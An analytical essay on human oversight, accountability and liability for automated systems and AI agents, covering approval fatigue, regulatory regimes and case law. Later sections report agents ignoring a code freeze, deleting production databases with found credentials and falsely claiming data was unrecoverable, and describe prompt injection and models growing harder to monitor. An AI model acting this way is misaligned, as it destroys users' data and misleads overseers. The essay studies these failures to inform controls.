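Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. So the company had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a sign of approval fatigue, in which people approve by reflex after many harmless requests.

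The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But this doesn't explain why they became less careful as each session went on, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check.

People seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a single action. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, compared with 3% of its individual actions. Many of the plan rejections probably reflected preferences about the work rather than safety concerns, but they show that people were reading the plans.

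### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one. The total is

10,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 83 hours a day

That would take more than ten people working eight hours without breaks, or about 14 if each can manage six hours of careful review. Thirty seconds may be enough for a short command, but not for a loan application. At five minutes per action, the company would need over 100 people.

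Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and the reviewers do as well as Anthropic's testers. On average, they will stop 1.4 harmful actions a day, with about 61 hours of work for each one stopped. They will approve the other 8.6, and the company's records will show that an employee checked and accepted each one.

Adding a second reviewer to each action would double the cost. If the two made mistakes independently, they would together catch about 25% of the harmful actions. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because both would see the same screen and each might rely on the other.

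### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash but never correctly identified her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during self-driving, and had not done enough to keep operators attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023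 and received three years' probation.

The operator was partly to blame, but Elish's idea can still apply. Uber had given the operator a task that people are known to do badly, and she was the only one to face criminal punishment.

An employee who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day is in a similar position. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that oversight can become "procedural theater", in which an official stays responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine. In Bovens's terms, the forum can question an actor, but that actor can't explain why the system made the recommendation or why the company gave reviewers 30 seconds. The forum can avoid this by examining the company as well as the reviewer, as the UK regulators did when they held Citigroup responsible after a trader dismissed warnings.

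### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies legitimize flawed systems. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether to use it at all.

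Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify that use and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to review the justification and evidence. Walter (2023) similarly argued that the EU's draft AI Act should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

The experiments support Green's first criticism, at least for people who approve a steady stream of outputs. His second is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have abandoned without the promise of oversight. But the law can create the incentive he describes. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may escape the restriction by adding a reviewer who agrees with nearly everything. In the SCHUFA ruling, the court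 narrowed this loophole by considering how strongly the lender relied on the score.

### The case for keeping a person

Defenders of human review have a good point that people can consider facts nobody gave the machine. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies automation, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision aids are brittle because their designers cannot anticipate every relevant condition. The pandemic was one such condition for the car lenders in Khoei's study, where human underwriters adjusted to it but the models did not.

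A person can also review decisions on appeal, which avoids many of the problems found in the experiments. The reviewer sees only disputed cases, so there are fewer to review, and the person appealing may bring new evidence, such as a payslip. In a welfare case, this could reveal months without work that didn't show in an average. But appeals help only people who know about the decision and have the time and confidence to contest it.

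Even weak review may be worthwhile if a mistake would be very expensive. In the staffing example, 83 hours of review a day at $40 an hour costs about $3,300 and stops 1.4 harmful actions. The review pays for itself if the average harmful action would cost more than about $2,450. That would easily justify reviewing an agent that sends million-dollar payments, but not one that issues $20 refunds.

Michigan's MiDAS system made wrong fraud findings less often when employees took part, which also suggests that some human involvement is better than none. But 44% of the findings employees took part in were still wrong, so their involvement is weak evidence that a particular decision was sound.

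### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including hiring and credit assessment software, so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the necessary measures depend on the risks, the context and the system's autonomy.

The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article does not require a person to approve every decision, so a company can often comply by having someone monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts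 on it.

Article 26 also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles directly address information, competence and authority. They do not set a minimum time per case or expressly protect a reviewer who often disagrees with the system, though a court might interpret "support" to include both.

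Article 14 of the Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, so Walter's complaint that the Act gives no consideration to human error in supervision is slightly overstated. But in Skitka's research, training about that bias did not reduce the number of events people missed. Article 14 also does not require companies to measure how many mistakes their overseers catch, for example by planting known errors among the cases they review.

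The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as lending and hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. There are therefore no results yet by which to judge Article 14.

### Doubts among financial regulators

Financial regulators have become more skeptical of human review. In May 2026, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability mattered more than keeping a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

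Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that financial rules were not designed for autonomous agents. In *Agents of change* (2026), she said that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic" and that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed". Members of the Bank's advisory group on AI had already discussed the problem, according to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

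In a June 10 consultation report, the Financial Stability Board listed the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among the misconceptions that can weaken oversight. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the report's oversight recommendations stem partly from the limits of human review at scale.

Michael Hsu, who ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) until early 2025, described a human in the loop as one of the things that "feel right" but do not suit AI, in the StationLM interview *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026). He would rather build limits into the agents' software, but he expects regulators to demand more human review once something goes wrong.

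None of these officials proposes eliminating accountability for what an agent does. If a second AI system monitors the agent, a person still has to choose the monitor, decide what it should stop, and explain its failures.

The FSB's report describes a bank that uses people more selectively. Its AI agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud team must approve each new rule before software applies it to millions of payments a day. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year, though the bank's account doesn't separate the effect of the team's approvals from that of the agent. The team makes far fewer decisions than if it reviewed payments one by one, and if a rule blocks thousands of honest customers, the bank can ask the team why it approved the rule.

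## Who answers and who pays when an automated decision goes wrong

A bank can question a fraud team that approved a bad rule, but in most of the failures described so far, nobody approved the particular action that caused the damage. Many people contributed to it, often years apart, and few intended the result.

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about why it is hard to hold anyone responsible when an automated decision goes wrong. The cause could be the size of organizations, the way people treat software, or machines that nobody can fully predict, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

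### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to blame any one of them. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) extended the argument to companies. Blaming only individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organization treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

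Thompson still thinks we can hold individuals responsible more often than we do. In his view, a person is responsible if they helped cause the outcome and did not act out of ignorance or compulsion. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because everyone involved could use it. He also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

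Under this standard, responsibility at Knight Capital falls on whoever left the firm without a procedure for checking installations, rather than on the technician who missed the eighth server. Any experienced manager would expect a technician to miss a server eventually. But the manager's mistake also looks small beside a $460 million loss, and Thompson accepts that individual blame often won't account for the whole harm.

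His remedy is to make specific people responsible for finding and correcting weaknesses in an organization before they cause a disaster. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but the two can conflict because much inside knowledge comes from friendships with colleagues. At Two Sigma, such an overseer would have had to explain why the firm left its model settings open to changes for more than four years after employees recognized the problem.

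### Bugs, scapegoats and software without liability

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in computing. The first was "many hands", meaning that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The second was the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. The third was blaming the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth was "ownership without liability", in which software companies claim the rights to their products but deny responsibility for what the products do.

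Nissenbaum updated this list for machine learning in 2022 with Cooper and other colleagues. They argue that the excuse about bugs has become more plausible, because even a good statistical model makes errors. If a system for detecting skin cancer is 94% accurate, its developer can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%.

Counting errors can show when a developer is wrong to dismiss them as expected. At a 6% error rate, 1,000 independent cases should produce about 60 errors, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 45 and 75. If there are 90, something else has probably gone wrong. This check is possible only if the developer committed to an error rate in advance and someone records the outcomes.

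Financial regulators have not accepted bugs as an excuse. In 2017, Commonwealth Bank blamed a coding error for most of its missing cash reports, but it still had to answer for failing to notice the problem for nearly three years. But the large penalties described so far fell on organizations that used faulty software, not on the companies that sold it to them.

### Machines that learn

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines create a deeper problem. His argument has four steps:

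1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behavior only if they have enough control over it.
2. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through a manual, which describes how the machine will behave.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

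One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns from traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and an elevator that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. Matthias thought society would have to accept such gaps in responsibility or give up learning machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

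The main weakness is in the third step. The manufacturer can predict that some passenger will be stranded, even if it can't predict which one. It could add a fixed rule that sends an elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes. By Thompson's standard, not knowing the exact event doesn't excuse failing to guard against that kind of event. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without adequate warnings, though he adds that no safer system may be available.

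A different reply is that organizations can remain liable whatever their machines do. Employers already pay for many mistakes by employees whose behavior they can't fully predict. Thompson points out that we can fine an organization without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. But Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and this reply addresses only who pays, not whether any person deserves blame.

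The financial cases offer little evidence of such a gap, but few of them involved learning machines. Knight's router, Starling's sanctions screening and Robodebt all followed fixed rules, and investigators could trace each failure to human choices. The credit models in Khoei's study are closer to Matthias's examples. Nobody at the car lenders could have predicted COVID-19, but people decided how much to rely on the software once the pandemic began. In most of these cases, people could have found out about the problem but did not check for it.

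### Three kinds of liability in fast markets

In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the legal scholar Yesha Yadav argued that the law's usual tests for liability all fit algorithmic trading badly.

Intent works as a test for liability when a program's design makes the fraud obvious, as in Sarao's spoofing. It works less well when a program disrupts the market while pursuing a legitimate aim, for example by placing and canceling huge numbers of orders to find the best price.

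Under a negligence standard, a firm's liability depends on whether it took reasonable care. Some error is unavoidable when people must program their trades in advance, so regulators have to decide how much to tolerate. If they tolerate a lot, firms have little reason to be careful. But even under a strict standard, small errors can spread through connected markets, and regulators will have time to pursue only the worst offenders.

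Strict liability makes a firm pay even if it took every precaution. Yadav compares a trading firm with a toy manufacturer that expects 5% of its toys to be defective. The manufacturer can estimate its costs and set money aside, but the trading firm can't, because the damage depends on how other firms' programs react and may far exceed the firm's assets.

A simple model shows why this last point matters. Suppose a firm is worth *W*, and its program has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* to others. The most it would rationally pay to eliminate the risk is

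*p* × min(*H*, *W*)

Suppose a firm is worth $50 million and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the firm can lose only $50 million, so its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. It would refuse to buy a safeguard that costs $2 million a year, even if the safeguard would prevent all of the expected harm. Raising the penalty beyond what the firm can pay does not help.

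It is also unclear who else should help pay for the losses. Yadav describes a faulty Goldman Sachs program that bought about 800,000 option contracts in 17 minutes while other traders kept selling to it. Those traders arguably made the problem worse, but requiring traders to stop whenever something looks wrong could leave a market without buyers or sellers.

Her criticism fits the 2010 flash crash better than Knight's collapse. Rule 15c3-5 had already specified the controls Knight needed, while the mutual fund in the flash crash broke no comparable rule. A negligence standard therefore works reasonably well when regulators can identify the necessary precaution beforehand, but poorly when many lawful programs cause harm together. Even when the standard works, a fine alone does not compensate the investors who traded at distorted prices.

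### Naming a senior manager in advance

Britain has tried to solve the problem of many hands by deciding in advance whom to question if something goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had avoided accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed, taking effect for banks in March 2016 and for most other financial firms in December 2019.

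Under this regime, each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, a document for regulators that lists the parts of the business the manager answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalize the manager only if they show that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament removed that requirement in 2016.

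The regime extends to automated systems. The PRA expects a firm to give a senior manager responsibility for algorithmic trading, as it does for banks' models. The FCA also requires firms to certify every year that the people who approve trading algorithms, or monitor their compliance, are fit for the job. UK regulators could therefore have asked which executive was responsible for Citigroup's missing limit in London, although in their published notices they penalized only the firm.

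Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms must name executives responsible for particular functions, including information technology and, at banks, the prevention of money laundering. These executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of certain financial laws. If they fail, their employer must cut their bonuses, and regulators can disqualify them. The law includes no direct fines for executives who fail in these duties, whereas British regulators can fine executives for such failures.

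### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. According to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, some customers waited over six months for normal service, and the bank paid £32.7 million in redress.

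UK regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

The PRA's case against Abarca was about how he had satisfied himself that SABIS, the sister company that built and ran TSB's platform, was ready. His statement of responsibilities covered the migration, and he was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. The PRA did not accuse him of creating the faults in configuration, capacity and coding that were the technical causes of the failure.

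Seventeen days before the migration, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence in the platform. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied on SABIS's suppliers' confirmations, some of which contained caveats. The PRA considered parts of these assurances "statements of good intention or expectation", not evidence that the work was complete. Abarca told colleagues that TSB could rely on the letter. He did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically, and the board never received the letter.

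After earlier, smaller launches on the platform also ran into problems, Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's abilities. He had played a major part in postponing the migration from November 2017, but the PRA still concluded that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable behavior for someone in his position.

TSB's failure was a botched computer project, not a bad automated decision, but managers who buy an AI system may also have to rely on the vendor's assurances because they don't understand it themselves. The Abarca case suggests that a manager should ask for completed test results, tell the board about caveats and reassess the vendor after early problems.

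This result took five years, and because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. His fine was less than 0.2% of TSB's. A fine of that size may still deter executives, because they pay it from their own money and can find it harder to get another senior job.

### How the regime applies to AI

Britain has no separate AI rules for financial firms, so regulators rely on existing law. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for more clarity. The committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

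The FCA first pointed to 2024 guidance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). The lawyer David Rundle complained that these examples revealed little about what regulators expect, as Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reported. In November the FCA added a page on AI agents and reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

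This reminder rules out the claim that an agent is responsible for its own mistakes, but it doesn't specify how well a manager must understand a model that even its developers can't fully explain. Detailed rules could let managers escape blame by completing a checklist, but if the standard is too vague, they may avoid useful systems or collect paperwork mainly to protect themselves.

### Customers, companies and vendors

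Outside finance, there is often no named executive to hold responsible, so the injured person must decide which company to pursue. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. Air Canada then refused him the discount because its policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after the trip.

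In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows that ordinary negligence law can deal with a company's simple attempt to blame its software.

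A company that compensates a customer may try to recover the money from its software vendor, but the contract can prevent this. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for an AI system, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the system causes $5 million in losses, the company must cover the other $4.8 million. The vendor may be the only party able to fix the system, yet it has much less to lose than the company does.

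*Mobley v. Workday* could give some injured people a direct claim against the vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs and got none of them. He sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the court allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* notes that the ruling depended heavily on how much the software decided by itself.

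In May 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) cautioned that the standard for this step is low and that a court can reverse it after examining the evidence. In mid-2026 Judge Rita Lin rejected most of Workday's latest attempt to dismiss parts of the case, according to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026). The law firm Duane Morris described that ruling as mainly procedural. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday is liable.

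If the agency theory succeeds, vendors will have a stronger reason to test their products for discrimination. They are also better able than employers to do this, since one employer may have too few applicants to notice a pattern that is obvious across hundreds of employers.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant isn't automatically liable and can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame another company, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

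Matthias's problem could therefore return as an argument about foreseeability. A company can still argue in a California court that nobody could have expected what its agent did, even though it can't argue that the agent acted alone. The court would then have to decide how specifically the company should have foreseen the harm. The company's argument would be hard to win under Thompson's standard, but Matthias's reasoning would support it.

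### Who paid and who was punished

The table compares the main failures discussed so far. It includes public action against individuals, but not lost jobs or bonuses.

| Failure | Harm | Penalty or payment by the organization | Action against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Over 20,000 trades at extreme prices, later canceled | None for the mutual fund company | Sarao: home confinement for spoofing |
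| Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million loss; distorted share prices | $12 million | None in the SEC's order |
| JPMorgan, 2012 | At least $6.2 billion loss | About $920 million | Achilles Macris, a senior London executive: fined £792,900 for not being open with the regulator |
| Commonwealth Bank, 2012–15 | 53,506 late reports | A$700 million | None in the settlement |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Over A$750 million wrongly recovered | Settlements of A$1.2 billion and A$475 million | Two findings of corrupt conduct; 12 officials found in breach of the public service code |
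| MiDAS, 2013–15 | About 34,000 wrong automatic fraud findings | About $41 million in refunds and a settlement | None in the settlement |
| Uber test car, 2018 | One death | No criminal charge | Safety operator: three years' probation |
| TSB, 2018 | Long disruption to banking | £48.65 million, plus £32.7 million in redress | Chief information officer: fined £81,620 |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $48 million loss; brief fall in European shares | £61.6 million | None in the UK notices |
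| Starling, 2017–23 | Sanctions checks against 39 of 3,088 names | £29 million | None in the FCA's notice |
| Two Sigma, 2019–23 | $165 million in losses to clients | Losses repaid, plus $90 million | One researcher charged with fraud in 2025 |
| TD Bank, 2018–24 | $18.3 trillion of payments unmonitored | About $3.1 billion | No executives in the settlements; two employees charged separately |

Organizations usually paid, which supports the argument that they remain liable whatever their software does. Authorities took action against individuals less often, and mostly when they suspected dishonesty. Sarao misled other traders, Macris was not open with his regulator, and prosecutors accused the TD Bank employees of helping criminals.

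Only one executive in the table, TSB's chief information officer, received a fine for poor oversight of a system. The Robodebt inquiry criticized officials for a lack of care, but the government could not impose workplace penalties on those who had already left. The Uber safety operator's case fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

These 12 cases can't show how often regulators punish executives, because they are not a random sample, and TSB was included because its executive was fined. A firm may also settle before anyone finishes investigating its managers, and unsuccessful investigations often remain secret. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, but an open investigation may end without a public finding.

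The table also can't show that automation protects executives, because it contains no comparable failures in which people made all the decisions. Regulators may find it just as hard to punish executives for those failures. A fair test would compare similar failures in manual and automated departments of the same firms, including cases that ended privately with a dismissal or a smaller bonus.

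## Which of these controls still work for AI agents

Most of the software that failed in these cases did one narrow job. Knight's router sent orders, and Starling's screening tool compared names. The controls on such software depend on the job being narrow. For example, a firm can cap order size only because every order has a size. An AI agent may do many different jobs, so a control that suits a trading program may not suit an agent.

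Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, checks them against orders, asks employees about discrepancies, updates the accounts and sends payments. The table compares this agent with three older kinds of software.

| Feature | Trading algorithm | Credit model | Screening rule | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of actions | Yes: place, change or cancel an order | Yes: produce a score | Yes: raise an alert or stay silent | No, if it can write messages or run code |
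| Measurable outcome | Profit or loss, within seconds | Repayment, after months | Only for alerts, since missed cases stay hidden | For payments, but less so for emails |
| Stable version | Usually, until the firm changes it | Usually, until the lender changes it | Yes, apart from updates to the list | Often not, because the vendor may update the model |
| Repeatable behavior | Usually | Yes | Yes | Not reliably: the same request can lead to different steps |
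| One owner | Usually a trading desk | The model owner | The compliance department | Often several companies and departments |
| Reversible results | Rarely | Until the lender pays out the money | Staff can reopen an alert but not recall a payment | Depends on the action |

A company can make an agent more like the older software by giving it fewer tools, but the agent then becomes less useful.

### Limits and permissions

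Limits work as well for AI agents as for employees when the action passes through another system that can measure it. Payment software that rejects every transfer above $10,000 does so whether an employee or an agent requested it. But when an agent writes an email or runs code, there is no obvious number to check.

Limits on single actions also do little to control combinations of actions. An agent with 20 tools can take ten steps in 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) different sequences, too many for anyone to review in advance. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both can leak the file.

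Attackers can cause such a leak through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read. In his StationLM interview, Michael Hsu, the former head of the OCC, warned bankers about what the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". A system has this trifecta if it can access private information, reads material from outsiders and can send information out. The invoice agent has all three features, and anyone can send it outside material by emailing an invoice.

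Companies sometimes rely on written instructions to restrain an agent, but the agent can still violate them. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, which lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing the code and then deleted the app's production database, which held live records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

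Lemkin's freeze was not a hard block by the standard ESMA applies to trading limits, because the agent could ignore it. SaaStr concluded that Replit's design made a real freeze impossible.

Nobody at SaaStr had knowingly given the agent access to live records. Replit used a single database for both testing and live data, and Lemkin had assumed there were two. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible". Replit then began giving each app separate databases for testing and live use, and restricted the agent to the test database by default. This hard block works even if the agent misunderstands or disregards an instruction.

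A similar accident in April 2026 showed that separate environments are not enough if the agent can find a key to the other one. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

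The agent had been working in a test environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an access token it had found. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could also delete live data. Railway's system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation.

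The bound on Knight Capital's losses, *r* × *m* × *t*, helps explain how this accident differed from Knight's. Knight's router lost little on each of millions of actions, while PocketOS's agent did its damage in one. Slowing the agent down would not have helped, because *m*, the most that a single action can lose, was the value of the whole database. The company could have reduced *m* by removing the agent's ability to delete live data, or by keeping a recent backup where the agent couldn't reach it.

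### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A kill switch also partly works for AI agents. A company can shut down an agent quickly, but jobs that the agent started on other systems may continue. Under RTS 6, a trading firm must know which algorithm sent each order so that it can cancel the right ones. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to give it credentials that no person or other program shares, then revoke them all at once.

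The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to cut off access quickly. Human attackers, not a malfunctioning agent, directed the theft, but they used one of Binance's own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarized Binance's report on the theft. The attackers proceeded in stages:

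1. In June an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered software tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned what the engineer and their colleagues did.
2. In September a second engineer attended fake job interviews and downloaded an "assignment" that contained malicious code.
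3. On October 20 the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third one.
4. On the first engineer's computer, they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy new software.
5. On October 29 they used that engineer's credentials on the third engineer's computer to launch the theft.

Muncaster does not explain what the AI tool did to get the attackers into the other two computers. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, considers the tool the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he described the other steps as classic techniques, such as using an "over-broad deployment permission", and said that "none of it required a model". So it would be wrong to conclude that AI caused the theft, although Binance rebuilt both the tool and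 the controls on who could use it.

The first transfers took four minutes. Binance suspended withdrawals after an internal alert, but The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that this didn't stop every transfer. Staff had to create new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorizations, and the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. A company that had already practiced this would presumably have been faster.

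When a company stops an action too late, it has to rely on reversing the result, and whether it can depends mostly on other systems. Lemkin recovered his data because Replit had kept earlier versions. PocketOS had more trouble because Railway stored the backups on the volume the agent deleted, and the newest backup elsewhere was three months old. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but the data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets. In its *Security Incident Update*, Binance promised to cover all losses itself.

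### Testing before and after release

Of these controls, validation works least well for AI agents because it depends on a stable version and repeatable behavior. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu argued that standard validation techniques can't be applied to generative AI at all. A valuation model only calculates values, whereas a generative model can produce outputs nobody designed it to produce. Hsu said that testing the two may look similar but requires different skills.

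Hsu recommends other tests instead. Evaluations, or "evals", measure things like error rates and false statements, and continue after release. In red teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave. A bank can also run a second AI model alongside the first and investigate when their answers differ.

His claim is probably too strong for an agent like the one that pays invoices. The company can still do outcomes analysis by checking a sample of payments and counting the wrong ones, even though it can't review how the developers chose the model's variables, the way a bank would for a credit score. It is harder to judge how much a good result proves.

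Suppose the company tests the agent on 300 invoices and finds no harmful actions. If each invoice has a probability *p* of leading to harm, independently of the others, the chance of a clean test is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

The chance of a clean result is still about 5% when *p* is 1%, so a clean result can't confidently rule out a rate just below 1 in 100. At 10,000 invoices a day, that rate would produce almost 100 harmful actions daily. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a harmful action.

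Even those tests cover only one version of the agent. If the vendor updates the underlying model, or an employee rewrites the instructions, the old results may no longer apply. At Two Sigma, a researcher could change an approved model by editing a database. If an agent is open to prompt injection, a stranger may be able to change its behavior for one task by sending it a document. Red teaming might reveal this weakness, but a random sample of ordinary invoices won't, because attackers choose their invoices deliberately.

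### What an agent did and what it reports

Unlike a credit model, an agent can explain itself in fluent English, but its explanation is another output of the same system and may be wrong.

After deleting Lemkin's database, the Replit agent told him that restoring it was impossible, but he was able to restore it. SaaStr described the agent's message as a lie, but Masad, quoted in TechTarget, said the agent simply "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Either way, anyone who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. The Stack criticized Lemkin for accepting the agent's word that the data was unrecoverable.

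The PocketOS agent wrote a "confession", which Crane put in the title of his account. The Verge advised caution about the details because some came from the chatbot. An employee's confession is evidence partly because the employee remembers what they did and has something to lose by admitting it, whereas an agent's confession may only be a plausible reply to an angry question.

A company can't rely on the agent's intermediate reasoning either. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

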